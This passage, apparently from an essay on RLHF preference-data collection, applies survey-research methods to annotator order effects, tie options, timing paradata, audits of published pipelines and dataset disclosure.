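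Annotators' written explanations may also fail to show what influenced their choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* used an AI model to classify the reasons annotators gave, and reports that 90.1% mentioned qualities such as helpfulness or correctness, 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user. The paper takes this as a sign that its instructions to focus on substance worked. They may have, but annotators who have just read such instructions will also tend to write about substance, even if something else influenced their choices.

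Order effects therefore call for randomised experiments, which don't depend on anyone noticing the cause. Interviews can then help explain the mechanism. For example, think-aloud interviews might show that people stop reading the second response halfway through, even if none of them would say that its position mattered.

### Ties and "don't know"

Survey researchers have long argued over whether to offer a "don't know" option. Offering it lets people who are satisficing avoid thinking about the question, but leaving it off forces others to invent an opinion.

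In the 2022 tweet experiment, half the annotators had the option. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter report that fewer than 3% chose it and that it didn't change the overall distribution of labels. They also cite a study in which annotators could mark their labels as uncertain. Annotators did so more often for some kinds of text, and the trained model performed worse on those kinds too. Neither result suggests that annotators abuse the option, although both tasks involved labelling rather than preferences.

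The low figure may not carry over to pairwise comparisons, where annotators have more than one reason not to choose. They may find the responses equally good, lack the knowledge to judge them, or think both are unacceptable. In Bansal and colleagues' comparison of ratings and choices, about 31% of the combined verdicts on the choice screen were ties. A single "no preference" button would mix these reasons, so separate buttons for a tie and for "I can't judge this" would be more informative.

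How developers process the answers matters as much as which options the screen offers. Suppose 100 annotators compare two responses, and 30 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 see no difference. If the screen forces a choice and places the responses on random sides, the 60 should split about evenly, so A wins 60% of the time and the reward model learns a reward gap of 0.41. If the screen allows ties and the developer drops them, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, A wins 75% of the remaining choices and the gap becomes 1.10. Counting each tie as half a win for each response brings the gap back to 0.41. A forced choice therefore does less harm than it seems to, provided the sides are random.

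*HelpSteer3-Preference* offers a "neither response is valid" option and removes a pair if any of its three to five annotators chooses it. If each annotator independently chose the option 3% of the time, this rule would remove 9% of pairs with three annotators and 14% with five. The removed pairs would probably include many of the hardest prompts, so developers should at least keep a record of them.

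### What timing records can show

Survey researchers use "paradata", which is information about how people answered, such as the time spent on each screen, the device and sometimes mouse movements. It helps them identify people who rush, and some web surveys ask those people to slow down. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite an experiment in which such messages worked without making people quit, and they suggest trying the same with annotators.

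For preference data, speed is at best a rough guide to carelessness. De Langis and colleagues recorded which words annotators uncovered with the mouse and for how long. Annotators who disagreed about a pair spent 338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315 for those who agreed, and were more likely to go back and forth between the responses. Slow reading probably reflects a difficult choice, so a filter that removed the fastest judgements might discard many easy and reliable ones. The 7% difference is also far too small to identify individual careless annotators.

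People read about the same share of words whether they agreed or not, but they skipped more words in the response they rejected (about 22 on average) than in the one they chose (about 16), mostly near the end. De Langis and colleagues suspect that people recognise the weaker response early and stop. Some people may instead reject a response because they never reached its best part. If developers randomise which side each response appears on and record what people read, they can check whether people skip more of whichever response they read second.

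A developer who finds from these records that people rarely reach the end of long responses could ask a question about the last paragraph, as de Langis and colleagues suggest, or shorten the responses. A split ballot could then show whether the change affects people's choices as well as how much they read.

Recording the time per item takes almost no effort. Mouse tracking slows people down, so de Langis and colleagues recommend paying them more, and detailed traces also raise privacy concerns. For most projects, the start and end time of each judgement will be enough to study changes over a session, as long as the project also records who made each judgement.

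### How published pipelines compare with survey standards

In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, 2026), D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth examined how far RLHF meets survey researchers' own standards. They studied OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onwards, focusing on how the company selected and instructed annotators.

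They conclude that current pipelines fall short in four areas: construct validity (whether the answers measure what the developer means by a word such as "helpful"), the definition of the population whose preferences the data should represent, how developers combine the answers, and how they interpret the result.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* illustrates the problem with combining answers. It keeps the three annotations of each pair that agree most closely, which can make a three-to-two split among five annotators look unanimous. Anyone who sees only the final data will then overestimate how much the annotators agreed.

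D'Alonzo and colleagues also argue that RLHF resembles content moderation, because developers tell annotators in advance what counts as good behaviour. This complicates the case for survey remedies such as cognitive interviews, which can help a developer get all annotators to read "helpful" in the same way. The data then measure how well responses meet the developer's definition more than what people would prefer if left to themselves. Either aim is legitimate, but problems arise when a developer collects data on how well responses meet its definition and describes them as data on what people prefer.

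Public documents don't show everything a company does, and OpenAI may have run tests that it never published. D'Alonzo and colleagues' claims are better supported when they say that outsiders can't tell whether it did, and that companies currently disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate whose values a system reflects.

### What datasets should disclose

American pollsters faced similar complaints. In 2014 their professional association, AAPOR, started a Transparency Initiative whose members agree to publish the wording and order of their questions, how they recruited people and how they weighted the results. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter note that members' polls have been more accurate than those of other firms. Disclosure may not be the cause, since pollsters who already use careful methods may be more willing to join.

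For preference data, the useful list is longer, because each check needs its own records.

| What a researcher wants to check | What the dataset must contain |
|---|---|
| Position effects | The side of each response, and how the software assigned it |
| Sequence effects | A stable code for each annotator, the order of their judgements, and session times |
| Wording and layout | Full instructions, screenshots, and the version used for each judgement |
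| Differences between models | The model and version that wrote each response |
| Unstable judgements | Some repeated pairs, both unchanged and swapped |
| Different readings of a term | Several items that test the same idea, and basic facts about the annotators |
| Selective removal | Ties, skipped pairs and discarded judgements, with reasons |

The collection software already has most of this information, but the published file omits it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that records of how a company routes tasks to people are often missing. Without them, a researcher can't tell whether an annotator's choices changed because of the earlier items or because the company started sending that person a different kind of prompt.

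Stable codes and detailed timings could help someone identify an annotator, so developers may have to coarsen the times or restrict access to the full records. Contracts can also prevent sharing. Lambert warns that data companies' default terms often prohibit customers from releasing the data they buy, so a developer who wants others to run these checks has to negotiate that right before collection begins.
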